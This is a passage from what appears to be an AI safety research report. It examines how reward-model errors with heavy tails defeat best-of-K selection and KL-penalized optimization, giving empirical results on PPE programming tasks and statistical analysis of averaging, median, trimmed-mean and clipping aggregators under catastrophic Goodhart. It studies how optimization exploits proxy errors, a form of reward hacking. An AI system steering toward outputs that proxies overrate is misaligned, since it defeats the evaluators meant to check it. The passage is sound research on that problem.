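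If answers are either right or wrong, we can measure the error more directly, because a wrong answer has a true value of 0 and its score equals its error. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend a log-survival plot of only the wrong answers' scores. If the error is independent of true value, the slope of that plot at high scores determines whether best-of-K selection keeps improving, levels off or returns to the average.

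The tail of a score also depends on the scale on which it is expressed. If a score has an exponential tail of scale b, then e raised to that score has a power-law tail with index 1/b. This transformation preserves the order of the candidates, so best-of-K selection with a single proxy picks the same winner. But it changes the result of training with a KL penalty and the mean of several proxies. So a heavy-tailed score need not harm best-of-K selection with one proxy, even where it would be dangerous if averaged with other proxies.

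Zhang and colleagues cite Kwa and colleagues as evidence that reward-model scores are heavy-tailed, although Kwa and colleagues mostly found the opposite. In some of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues made the rewards heavy-tailed on purpose by applying an order-preserving power transformation or adding random noise. Those experiments test remedies for heavy tails and don't show how often heavy tails occur.

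### Looking for downturns in real candidate pools

Because the winner in best-of-K selection depends only on the order of the scores, Gui and colleagues look at how often answers are correct at each rank. Let Q(u) be the average true value of candidates whose score is higher than a share u of the others. The winner's average true value is then

∫ Q(u) · K · u^(K−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

As K grows, the weight K · u^(K−1) shifts towards u = 1. At K = 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. The winner's true value can fall as K grows only if Q falls somewhere. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still fail because of the 1 per cent of answers it scores highest.

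In a first study, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems and 1,319 school math problems. Four reward models scored the answers, once with the question and once without it, giving 16 conditions. Correctness did not fall by a statistically reliable amount as K rose to 256 in any of the eight conditions that included the question.

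Only the Tulu-3 8B reward model clearly failed, and only on competition problems without the question. Correctness peaked at K = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 percentage points at K = 256 (95 per cent interval 3.2 to 8.8). In this test, Gui and colleagues had also presented the answer as if it were the user's message, and they name this change of format as a possible cause. When they kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the peak moved to K = 96 and the fall shrank to an unreliable 0.8 points, so the missing question does not fully explain the failure.

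A second study used PPE, a public collection of answers for testing reward models, published by Frick and colleagues in 2024. It has 32 answers to each prompt, from four language models, on five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming and instruction following. Thirteen reward models scored the answers on every task, which gives 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. In six pairs, all in Python programming, the four highest-scored of the 32 answers were correct less often than the average answer.

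| Reward model on Python programming | Pairs of programs ranked correctly | Best K | Fall in correctness from best K to K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |

Gui and colleagues use "downturn" only for a reliable rise and fall, which only Eurus-7B showed. For the four models with a best K of 1, choosing a program by score was worse than choosing one at random. These models also ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so their errors were not confined to the extreme scores.

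The cause of the concentration in programming is unknown. The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13 per cent longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, to define the requested function and to include a description of it, but less likely to contain examples or tests. This fits a reward model that scores programs by their appearance without running them, but Gui and colleagues present the differences as descriptive only. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. With programs by Llama-3-8B, the top four choices of Eurus-7B were correct 13.0 percentage points more often than average, and with programs by Claude 3 Haiku they were correct 12.7 points less often.

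### Choosing a limit on K in advance

Gui and colleagues then tested whether a small audit could prevent such failures. They split the prompts for each pair in half and checked on one half whether the top four answers were correct less often than average. If so, they limited K to the value that worked best on that half; otherwise, they left K at 32. They measured the effect on the other half, then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests.

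A limit chosen on one half reliably helped on the other in nine of the 130 tests, eight of them in programming. The correctness of the top four answers predicted these nine cases very well. When a test where a limit helped was paired at random with one where it didn't, correctness was lower in the first 98 per cent of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 97 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers, did no better than guessing, at 36 per cent.

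Compared with always using K = 32, the limits raised correctness by 0.85 points across all 65 pairs and by 9.2 points in the six bad pairs. A softer rule, which picks at random but favours high ranks, gained about as much. The audit does not cover K above 32. Gui and colleagues also did not estimate tail weight on the PPE answers, because 32 scores per prompt are too few, so the rarity of downturns there is only indirect evidence about heavy tails.

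### Estimating the tail for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues use the Hill estimator to decide how far to trust a reward model on each prompt. Their scores lie between 0 and 1, and they call the scores heavy-tailed when many answers score near the maximum. They apply the estimator to 1/(1 − score), which turns a cluster of scores near 1 into a power-law tail. If the top three scores are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 and the fourth is 0.90, the gaps below 1 are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The estimate is the average of log(0.10/0.01), log(0.10/0.02) and log(0.10/0.05), or about 1.5. In practice they use about √K top scores, which is 32 at K = 1,024.

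Their method, Best-of-Tails, then picks an answer at random with a probability proportional to

(1 + (q − 1) · r/lambda)^(1/(q − 1)),

where r is the score, lambda sets how strongly to favour high scores, and q lies between 1 and 2. Near q = 1 the weight grows exponentially with the score, which comes close to best-of-K selection when lambda is small. At q = 2 it grows only linearly. The method sets q to 1 + H/(H + H_0), where H is the estimate for the prompt and H_0 is the median estimate over all prompts. A prompt with many near-maximal scores therefore gets the more cautious rule.

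Hsu and colleagues tested the method with four reward models and K up to 1,024, on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended instructions. Best-of-K selection often raised correctness at first and then lowered it, while the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat all the alternatives with one pairing of a language model and a reward model on competition mathematics, matched best-of-K selection with another on multiple-choice questions, and did only as well as the linear rule with a third on school mathematics.

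Downturns like these were rare in the pools of Gui and colleagues. The difference may arise because the two groups had only one reward model in common, and because Hsu and colleagues searched up to 1,024 candidates instead of 32 or 256. The success of Hsu and colleagues also doesn't show that errors have power-law tails, because the scores have a ceiling and the estimate is calculated without the true values. They warn that the Hill estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 answers and can be misleading when scores fall into several clusters.

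### Heavy tails or errors that depend on true value?

Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in open reward models. If such errors are independent of true value, optimizing against the reward model should not lower true value, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually does. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value. Text that gets an unusually high error may have features that people dislike. They also leave open that a better search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI might have had heavy-tailed errors even though open ones don't.

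The programming results allow a sharper test. If errors are independent of true value, however heavy their tails, raising a candidate's true value raises its score by the same amount, which can't reduce its chance of winning. Better candidates therefore win at least as often as worse ones, so the winner's average true value can't be below that of a random pick, though heavy tails can remove the whole benefit of selection.

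On Python programming at K = 32, Starling-7B's choices were correct 16.5 points less often than random picks. Its errors there must therefore depend on whether the program is correct. The same is true of InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, whose losses in accuracy also persisted on the held-out prompts. Starling-7B's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal to Kwa and colleagues. Its tail might be heavier on programs, which are a different kind of text, but a heavy tail alone would not explain the loss in accuracy.

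Independent heavy-tailed errors have less direct support. They could still occur at values of K beyond those tested, and in rewards that don't come from a reward model. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed quantities are common. They mention financial returns, which would be the reward for a trading agent.

Both explanations can also be true at once. For answers that are right or wrong, Gui and colleagues show that the odds of being right at a score s equal the overall odds multiplied by p_1(s)/p_0(s), where p_1 and p_0 are the score densities of right and wrong answers. If an independent power-law error affects both groups, this ratio tends to 1 at high scores, and the accuracy of the selected answers returns to the average. If only the scores of wrong answers have a heavy tail, the ratio tends to 0, and nearly every selected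 answer is wrong when K is large. The ratio also tends to 0 if both groups' scores are Gaussian but those of wrong answers vary more, a pattern that Yano and colleagues often saw in mathematics and programming.

Separate log-survival plots for right and wrong answers would distinguish these cases. The plots need hundreds or thousands of answers per prompt. Hsu and colleagues have already generated 4,096 answers to each prompt in their mathematics and multiple-choice tests.

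## Why does averaging fail when errors have infinite variance?

Averaging works because the errors of different proxies partly cancel. If the errors are independent with standard deviation sigma, the mean of n of them has standard deviation sigma/√n, so averaging nine proxies cuts the standard deviation to a third. If the variance is infinite, the formula gives no finite answer, and the errors cancel much more slowly. The calculations below assume independent errors, since averaging reduces errors that the proxies share even less.

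### How fast the mean's error shrinks

Suppose the errors average zero and have power-law tails, with P(|X| > x) roughly c · x^(−alpha) and alpha between 1 and 2. The law of large numbers still holds, because it requires only that the mean exists. The mean of the n errors therefore tends to zero as n grows. To see how fast, start with the largest of the n errors for one candidate. As with the largest of K errors, its typical size is

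a = (cn)^(1/alpha).

The errors smaller than a do have a finite variance, of about alpha/(2 − alpha) · c · a^(2−alpha) each. Since cn equals a^alpha, the sum of n such errors has a variance of about alpha/(2 − alpha) · a². All the smaller errors together are thus about as large as the single largest one, and the whole sum has a spread proportional to n^(1/alpha). Dividing by n gives the mean a spread proportional to

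n^(−(1 − 1/alpha)).

When the tail index alpha is below 2, the usual central limit theorem fails, and the mean's error does not become Gaussian however many proxies there are. The sum of the n errors, divided by n^(1/alpha), approaches a stable distribution (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023, *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*). Adding independent draws from a stable distribution gives a distribution of the same shape, and the limiting distribution has the same tail index as the individual errors. When alpha is exactly 2 and the variance is infinite, the limit is still Gaussian, and the mean's spread shrinks like √(log n / n).

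| Errors | Spread with nine proxies, relative to one | Proxies for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | 0.33 | 100 |
| alpha = 1.8 | 0.38 | 178 |
| alpha = 1.5 | 0.48 | 1,000 |
| alpha = 1.2 | 0.69 | 1,000,000 |
| alpha = 1 (Cauchy) | 1 | impossible |
| alpha = 0.5 | 9 | impossible |

### Errors without a mean

Averaging independent standard Cauchy errors does not change their distribution. The characteristic function of one such error, which is the average of e^(itX), equals e^(−|t|). For the mean of n errors, it is the product of n factors e^(−|t|/n), which is again e^(−|t|). Since the characteristic function determines the distribution, the mean of a million proxies with these errors has the same error distribution as one proxy. Its typical largest error over 10,000 candidates is still 3,183.

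If alpha is below 1, averaging makes large errors more likely. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove this in *An unexpected stochastic dominance* for independent positive errors with P(X > x) = x^(−alpha) for x of at least 1. When alpha is 1 or below, a weighted average of several such errors is more likely than a single error to exceed any level above 1. For example, when alpha is 1, a single error has a 20 per cent chance of exceeding 5, and the mean of two errors has a 24.4 per cent chance. Averaging two proxies halves each extreme error but doubles the number of chances to get one, and with tails this heavy the second effect is stronger. Spreading the weights more evenly makes a large average even more likely, according to *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024).

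If errors have a finite mean, their average can't be more likely than a single error to exceed every level, because both have the same expected value. For symmetric errors without a mean, Chen and colleagues cite Ibragimov's 2009 result that averaging symmetric stable variables of this kind makes both large overestimates and large underestimates more likely.

### One extreme error is enough

When the mean of several power-law errors is very large, the cause is nearly always one extreme error. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. For the mean to exceed x, the sum must exceed nx. A single error above nx is enough, and any of the n proxies could supply it, so for large x

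P(mean > x) ≈ n · P(X > nx) = n^(1−alpha) · P(X > x).

*Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) gives a short proof for two nonnegative errors. If either error exceeds s, so does the sum, so the probability that the sum exceeds s is at least about 2 · P(X > s). For the upper bound, take a small fraction d. If the sum exceeds s, then either one error exceeds (1 − d)s or both exceed ds. The second case requires two rare events at once, so its probability falls like s^(−2·alpha) and becomes negligible next to the first. As d shrinks to zero, the upper bound also falls to 2 · P(X > s).

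In the standing example with nine proxies, a mean error of 141 requires a sum of about 1,265. The probability that one of the nine errors exceeds 1,265 is about one in 10,000, while the probability that two each exceed half that amount is about one in 28 million.

With Gaussian errors, by contrast, a very large mean comes from nine proxies that all overrate the candidate by a similar amount. The probability density of nine standard normal errors falls as the sum of their squares rises, and for a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when all nine errors are equal. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) explains that when two power-law errors have a very large total, the first error's share of it tends to either 0 or 1, with equal probability.

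Berger and colleagues also report that when the sum of the errors is extreme, the n − 1 errors other than the largest look like ordinary draws. So the winner of a large search by mean score usually has one absurdly high score and eight ordinary ones. Someone looking at all nine scores could see that something is wrong, but taking the mean discards that information.

### Nine proxies in the standing example

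The formula for P(mean > x) shows that averaging multiplies the tail by n^(1−alpha) and leaves the exponent alone. With nine proxies and alpha at 1.5, every large error becomes a third as likely. Solving K · P(mean > x) = 1 for 10,000 candidates gives a typical largest error of

292 · 9^(−1/3) = 141.

Gaussian errors with the same median size would fall by about two thirds, from 8.8 to 2.9. If the true values are standard normal, 141 is still far above the best candidate's 3.9.

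| Proxies averaged | Typical largest error | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 292 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 141 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.08 |

Cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 proxies, and even then the candidate with the highest mean is barely better than one picked at random. Yet the mean of 1,000 proxies is accurate for most candidates, with more than half of its errors smaller than 0.2. An evaluation on randomly chosen candidates would therefore make the panel of proxies look excellent.

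A larger search quickly cancels the benefit of averaging. Making large errors a third as likely has the same effect on the largest error as searching a third as many candidates, so the mean of nine proxies with 30,000 candidates has the same typical largest error as one proxy with 10,000. With Gaussian errors, it would take more than 10^28 candidates for the mean of nine proxies to reach that one proxy's typical largest error.

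Because the tail index stays the same, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues on catastrophic Goodhart applies to the mean whenever it applies to a single proxy. The factor n^(1−alpha) is a constant, so it doesn't affect whether the errors have a much heavier tail than the true value. For any fixed number of proxies, the winner's average true value returns to the overall average as K grows.

### Why weights do not help

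Giving some proxies more weight than others changes only the constant. For positive weights w_1, ..., w_n and independent errors with the same power-law tail, *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* states that

P(w_1·X_1 + ... + w_n·X_n > x) ≈ (w_1^alpha + ... + w_n^alpha) · P(X > x)

for large x. If the weights add up to 1 and alpha is above 1, the factor in front is smallest when all the weights are equal, which brings back n^(1−alpha). Putting half the weight on one of the nine proxies and a sixteenth on each of the others raises the typical largest error from 141 to 179.

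If some proxies have larger errors than others, unequal weights make large errors in the average less likely, but they don't change its tail index. Suppose the error of proxy j is s_j times a draw from a common distribution with tail index alpha. The weights that minimize the tail are then proportional to s_j^(−alpha/(alpha−1)). With alpha at 1.5, a proxy with errors twice as large as another's should get an eighth of the other's weight, compared with a quarter under the usual rule for finite variance.

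If the proxies have different tail indices, the mean has the tail index of the heaviest-tailed proxy. Suppose eight of the nine proxies have standard normal errors and the ninth has the errors of the standing example. The typical largest error of the mean is then about 292/9, or 32, and nearly all of it comes from the ninth proxy. Adding more good proxies reduces the ninth proxy's share of the mean, but with fixed weights, the power-law tail remains unless that proxy's weight is zero. The formula doesn't cover weights that depend on the scores, as in the trimmed mean.

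### Finite variance with a long tail

A finite variance ensures that the mean's standard deviation shrinks like 1/√n, but it says little about rare errors. The general guarantee is Chebyshev's inequality. For errors with mean zero and standard deviation sigma, it says that with a probability of at least 1 − delta, the size of the mean error is at most

sigma / √(n · delta).

For Gaussian errors, the corresponding limit is at most sigma · √(2 · log(2/delta) / n). Lugosi and Mendelson call the dependence on delta in Chebyshev's bound "exponentially worse" because it involves 1/delta instead of its logarithm.

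One might hope that Chebyshev's inequality is merely too cautious. Catoni (2010) shows in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* that it can't be improved much without further assumptions. For any level h, he constructs an error that takes only the values −nh, 0 and +nh, with

P(X = nh) = P(X = −nh) = sigma² / (2n²h²).

This error has mean zero and standard deviation sigma. If one proxy has an error of nh and the others have none, the mean error is exactly h. So the probability that the mean error is at least h in size is no less than

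(sigma² / (nh²)) · (1 − sigma²/(n²h²))^(n−1).

Chebyshev's upper bound for the same probability is sigma²/(nh²), and the second factor is close to 1 when h is large.

With nine proxies, sigma = 1 and h = 33.3, each proxy is exactly right for all but one candidate in 90,000, where it is off by 300 in either direction. The mean of the nine proxies is then off by at least 33.3 for about one candidate in 10,000. If the errors were Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the mean would be off by 1.3 or more equally often.

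The dependence on delta matters because a search multiplies the chances of failure. Suppose we want to be 95 per cent sure that none of K candidates has a mean error beyond some limit. The probabilities of failure for the K candidates can add up, so the usual way to guarantee this is to require a failure probability of at most 0.05/K for each. Catoni makes the same point about choosing among K statistical models. The guaranteed limits for nine proxies with sigma at 1 are:

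| K | From finite variance alone | Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 149 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,491 | 1.8 |

The first limit grows like √K and the second roughly like √(log K). Searching a hundred times as many candidates therefore makes the finite-variance guarantee ten times weaker.

The √K column describes the worst case, and Catoni's construction uses a different distribution for each level h. For any single distribution with finite variance, the largest error grows more slowly than √K, though with a power law it can come close. With an alpha of 2.1, it grows as K^0.48. If the errors have a finite fourth moment, a bound by Catoni replaces the square root of K with a fourth root.

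The mean can also perform badly on distributions that are not contrived. Catoni simulated samples of 100 to 2,000 values from mixtures of two or three Gaussians. In some cases, an estimator that limits the influence of extreme values gave confidence intervals more than 25 per cent narrower than the mean's.

When errors follow a power law with alpha above 2, averaging makes small errors of the mean look roughly Gaussian, but large ones still come mostly from a single proxy. For large n, Berger and colleagues approximate the tail of the mean as the sum of the Gaussian tail that the central limit theorem predicts and the single-big-jump term n · P(X > nx). The approximation also gives a rough picture for nine proxies with Student t errors and 3 degrees of freedom, where the two terms are equal when the mean's error is about 1.5.

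In a search through 10,000 candidates, averaging the nine proxies cut the typical largest error from 22 to about 5, a bigger reduction than the factor of 1/√n would suggest. This is because extreme errors shrink like n^(−(1 − 1/alpha)) even when alpha is above 2, where that factor falls faster than 1/√n. But the largest error still grows like K^(1/3). With a million candidates it is back to about 24, while Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation would give a largest mean error of 2.7. Lugosi and Mendelson show that other aggregators, such as the trimmed mean and the median-of-means, can avoid Catoni's lower bound even when only the variance is known to be finite.

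## How does the median limit the effect of extreme errors?

The median of nine scores is the fifth highest, so one extreme score can't move it far. The median error exceeds x only if at least five of the nine errors exceed x. If the errors are independent and x is large, this is far less likely than one error exceeding x.

Take n = 2m + 1 proxies with independent errors, and write p for P(X > x). The number of errors above x follows a binomial distribution, so

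P(median error > x) = sum over j from m + 1 to n of C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j proxies out of n. For large x, p is small and the first term dominates:

P(median error > x) ≈ C(n, m + 1) · p^(m+1).

If p is c · x^(−alpha), the right-hand side falls like x^(−(m+1)·alpha). The median therefore has a tail index m + 1 times that of a single proxy. The same is true of the lower tail, because the median falls below −x only if m + 1 errors do. *Finite-sample comparison of L-estimators of location* (Jurečková, 1979) proves a version of this for symmetric errors in general, in terms of the logarithm of the tail probability.

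The same argument applies to every other position in the ranking. The r-th highest score has an upper tail index of r · alpha and a lower tail index of (n + 1 − r) · alpha. Using a score ranked below the median makes overestimates rarer and underestimates more common, and both effects are strongest for the minimum.

With an even number of proxies, the median is the average of the two middle scores, so it becomes huge if half of the errors are huge. The median of eight proxies therefore has the same tail index as the median of seven, since four huge errors are enough to make either one huge.

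### The sum for nine proxies

In the standing example, m is 4 and alpha is 1.5, so the median's tail index is 5 · 1.5 = 7.5. At x = 4, the probability p is 0.5 · 4^(−1.5), which is exactly one in 16. The binomial terms are:

| Errors above 4 | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 · p^5 · (1 − p)^4 | 0.0000928 |
| 6 | 84 · p^6 · (1 − p)^3 | 0.0000041 |
| 7 | 36 · p^7 · (1 − p)^2 | 0.0000001 |
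| 8 or 9 | 9 · p^8 · (1 − p) + p^9 | practically 0 |

They add up to 0.000097, so the median error exceeds 4 for about one in 10,000 candidates. The largest median error among 10,000 candidates is therefore typically about 4, compared with 292 for one proxy and 141 for the mean of nine.

For nine proxies and 10,000 candidates, the typical largest median error is always the level that a single proxy exceeds on 6.3 per cent of candidates, whatever the distribution. How large the errors beyond that level are makes no difference. This gives a quick comparison with the mean:

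| Errors of each proxy | Typical largest error, mean of nine | Typical largest error, median of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 5 | 2.1 |
| Standing example | 141 | 4.0 |
| Cauchy | 3,183 | 5.0 |

The biggest change is in the Cauchy row, because the median of nine Cauchy errors has a tail index of 5 and therefore a finite variance.

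The median is also much less affected by one bad proxy in an otherwise good panel. With eight Gaussian proxies and one that has the errors of the standing example, the typical largest error is 32 for the mean and 1.6 for the median. The median's error is large only when at least four of the Gaussian errors are also large, so its tail is light.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians developed these ideas for repeated measurements of one quantity. According to *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025), John Tukey proposed trimmed means in 1962 to handle data contaminated by outliers. The paper treats the median as the extreme case, in which trimming removes everything but the middle. Peter Huber developed estimators that cap each observation's influence instead of discarding any observations. Frank Hampel objected to the habit of deriving results as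 if a convenient model were strictly true, and gave normally distributed errors as the common example.

Hampel also introduced the breakdown point, in work that *The Breakdown Point*, by Davies and Gather, dates to 1968 and 1971. David Donoho in 1982, and Donoho and Huber in 1983, introduced the version for a finite sample, which is the smallest share of the scores that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can push the aggregate beyond any bound. Replacing one score is enough for the mean, so the mean of n scores has a breakdown point of 1/n. The median of nine scores has a breakdown point of 5/9 because five scores must be replaced.

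The breakdown point covers the worst case, in which the replaced scores are as bad as possible and wrong in a coordinated way, but it doesn't measure how likely that case is. The tail law gives a probability but assumes independent errors. If one flaw makes five proxies overrate the same candidate together, the breakdown point is still 5/9, but the median's tail is as heavy as the tail of that shared error.

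For independent errors, the two measures are closely connected. He, Jureckova and colleagues (1988), in *Tail Behavior of Regression Estimators and their Breakdown Points*, define the tail performance of an aggregate as

log P(|aggregate error| > x) / log P(|X| > x)

for very large x. With power-law errors, this is the number by which aggregation multiplies the tail index. Let b be the number of bad scores needed for breakdown. For symmetric errors and any translation-equivariant aggregator that never falls when a score rises, they prove that the tail performance lies between b and n − b + 1.

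The lower limit holds because, with fewer than b extreme scores, the aggregate stays within some fixed distance of the other scores. To exceed a very large x, it therefore needs at least b errors nearly as large as x or larger, and the probability of that is roughly p^b.

For the median of nine observations, b is 5 and both limits are 5, so its tail performance is 5 whether the errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. For the mean, b is 1 and the limits are 1 and 9. Its tail performance is 1 for power-law errors and 9 for Gaussian or Laplace errors. Huber's estimators match the median if the cap on each observation's influence has a fixed scale, as He and colleagues report.

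### Failure comes later, but it still comes

Extreme errors are much rarer with a tail index of 7.5 than with 1.5, but the tail still follows a power law. Kwa and colleagues prove their theorem on catastrophic Goodhart for a single error, but it also applies to the median of a panel because the median is translation equivariant. Under the same assumptions, the winner's true value therefore returns to the average as K grows.

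Numerical integration shows how long the return takes in the standing example if true values are standard normal:

| K | Typical largest median error | True value of the best candidate | True value of the winner by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 14 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

The last two columns are averages over many searches. At K = 10,000, the winner by median has a true value of 2.5 on average, compared with 0.016 for the winner by mean. The true value peaks at a few thousand candidates, so tests up to K = 1,000 would show only improvement.

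Beyond the peak, the winner's advantage over a random pick declines slowly. Under Gui and colleagues' approximation, it shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/7.5), so halving it takes about 180 times as many candidates. With the mean, halving it takes fewer than three times as many.

Adding proxies postpones the decline further, because every two extra proxies add alpha to the median's tail index. Going from nine proxies to 21 raises the index to 16.5 and lowers the typical largest error over a million candidates from 7.5 to about 3. Errors in the standing example are always at least 1 in size, so the median of an odd number of proxies can't have an error smaller than 1. If the errors clustered around zero, adding proxies would also keep reducing the median's ordinary errors.

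No other aggregator in this family removes the power law either. If all n errors exceed x, every aggregate that lies between the lowest and highest scores also has an error above x. The aggregate's error therefore exceeds x with probability at least p^n, so its upper tail index is at most n · alpha. Jureckova (1981), in *Tail-Behavior of Location Estimators*, similarly proved that for symmetric errors, the tail of any translation-invariant estimator shrinks at most n times as fast as the tail of one observation. A robust aggregator with a fixed number of proxies can therefore delay the failure, perhaps beyond any search that people will run, but can't prevent it.

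The median doesn't make a KL penalty reliable in theory either. Suppose a model changes so that 1 per cent of its outputs have median errors above 1,000. Its average error rises by about 11.5 at a KL divergence of 0.45. If instead one in 100,000 outputs has a median error above a million, the average error rises by the same amount at a divergence of only 0.0009. These divergences are roughly eight to ten times those for a single proxy, but they still tend to zero as the errors grow. However, the second case requires outputs that at least five proxies overrate by more than a million points, and such outputs may not exist if the reward models are bounded.

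### What the median costs when errors are light-tailed

If the errors are Gaussian, the mean is the better choice. Lugosi and Mendelson note that it is then optimal for every sample size and confidence level. The median uses only the order of the scores and the value of the middle one, so it discards information that the mean uses.

For large panels, the variance of the median is about

1 / (4 · n · f(0)²),

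where f(0) is the probability density of one error at the centre. A Gaussian error with standard deviation sigma has f(0) = 1/(sigma · √(2·pi)), which gives a variance of (pi/2) · sigma²/n. The mean's variance is sigma²/n, so the median needs about pi/2, or 1.57, times as many proxies for the same accuracy. About 14 proxies combined by their median are as accurate as nine combined by their mean.

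The loss is also modest in a search over 10,000 candidates, where the largest error is typically 1.5 with the median instead of 1.2 with the mean. Someone unsure about the tails might accept that loss as protection against extreme errors. But each proxy may take a lot of resources to run, and if the tails turn out to be light, the median needs 14 proxies to match the accuracy the mean gets from nine.

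When errors follow a Laplace distribution, the median of a large panel is more accurate than the mean for typical candidates, because the density has a sharp peak at the centre. But Jurečková found that the mean has thinner far tails than the median for Laplace errors, as well as for normal and logistic ones, a result she called surprising. Best-of-K selection depends on the far tail, so the mean has smaller extreme errors in a large enough search. With nine proxies, the mean already does slightly better at K = 10,000.

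This reversal extends to some heavy tails. If the tail falls like e^(−b·x^r) with r below 1, a large error x in the mean usually comes from one proxy with an error of nx, which has a probability of roughly e^(−b·(nx)^r). The mean's tail performance is therefore n^r. Jurečková proves that the mean beats the median whenever n^r exceeds the median's tail performance, which for nine proxies means 9^r > 5, or r above about 0.73. So the median clearly beats the mean under power-law tails, but the mean wins at extreme levels when the tail is only slightly heavier than exponential.

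### Skewed errors

The calculations so far assume that the median of the error distribution is zero or the same for every candidate. If overestimates and underestimates have different distributions, the error's median differs from its mean. The median of a panel of proxies then approaches V plus the median error, and adding more proxies doesn't remove that error.

The median of any distribution with finite variance lies within one standard deviation of its mean, a fact that Lugosi and Mendelson use in explaining the median-of-means. If the variance is infinite, the distance between the median and the mean has no such limit.

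Like any other bias, this gap does harm only if it differs between candidates. Suppose each error is s · (E − 1), where E is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The error averages zero, but it is negative 63 per cent of the time, and the median of nine such errors averages about −0.25 · s. If s is 1 for short answers and 4 for long ones, the median underrates short answers by 0.25 on average and long ones by 1.02. A long answer therefore has to be about 0.8 points better than a short one to get the same score on average. The mean doesn't have this bias, because the errors average zero for both kinds of answer.

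In other cases the mean is biased instead. If a proxy is exactly right on most candidates but a bug sometimes adds a large amount to its score, its error has a median of zero and a positive mean. Which aggregator is less biased depends on whether the median or the mean of the errors is zero. This can be checked on a sample of candidates with known true values, as long as the sample covers the different kinds of candidate.

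### When the minority is right

An extreme score has little effect on the median, whether the score is wrong or right. Suppose five proxies score two research summaries, D and E. Summary D reads well but cites a source that doesn't exist, and only proxy 5 checks references.

| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 6 |
| Proxy 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Proxy 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Proxy 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Proxy 4 | 7 | 6 |
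| Proxy 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Median | 7 | 6 |

The mean favours E, and the median favours D. Proxy 5 could give D a score of −1,000 without changing the median at all.

Proxies 1 to 4 all overrate D for the same reason, so their errors aren't independent and the tail law gives no protection. Yet the scores follow the same pattern as in the example with candidates A, B and C, where a single low score for B was a mistake and taking the median correctly limited its effect. The scores alone don't show whether a proxy that disagrees with the rest has malfunctioned or has detected something they missed.

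Outside information can help show which proxy is right. If one proxy is known to detect a specific defect reliably, its result can serve as a separate test that candidates must pass, instead of as one of five scores in the median. If nobody knows which proxy is likely to be right, a person can examine high-scoring candidates on which the proxies disagree strongly. The median hides this disagreement, so the individual scores are worth storing.

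### Proxies for different parts of a goal

Sometimes each proxy measures a different part of the true value. For example, a panel may score an answer separately for accuracy, clarity, completeness, safety and cost, where the true value is the average of the five. Differences between the scores are then mostly real, and the median discards them.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 | 9 |
| Clarity | 7 | 9 |
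| Completeness | 7 | 9 |
| Safety | 7 | 0 |
| Cost | 7 | 0 |
| True value (average) | 7 | 5.4 |
| Median | 7 | 9 |

The median favours G, which fails completely on two of the five parts. The median would be the same if those two scores were 8 instead of 0. A strong search makes this worse, because the candidates that rank highest are those that trade low scores on two parts for higher scores on the other three. The scores here contain no errors, so more accurate proxies wouldn't help.

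When each part has several proxies, one can take the median within each part and then average the medians. Suppose nine proxies with the errors of the standing example cover three parts, with three proxies per part. The median of three has a tail index of 3, and averaging three such medians does not change the index. The typical largest error over 10,000 candidates is then between 9 and 10. This is larger than the 4.0 for one median of all nine but far smaller than the 141 for their mean, and every part still counts towards the total.

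## What do trimming and clipping gain over the median?

The median of nine scores does not depend on how far the other eight lie from it. Trimming and clipping keep more of that information. The trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest scores and averages the rest, so with nine scores it is the ordinary mean if k is 0 and the median if k is 4. Clipping keeps every score but moves extreme ones to a limit before averaging.

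### The tail of a trimmed mean

If k errors are huge and positive, trimming removes all of them. With k + 1 huge errors, the smallest of them stays in the average of the remaining n − 2k scores. To lift that average above x on its own, it must exceed (n − 2k) · x. So for independent errors with a power-law tail and large x,

P(trimmed mean error > x) ≈ C(n, k + 1) · P(X > (n − 2k) · x)^(k+1).

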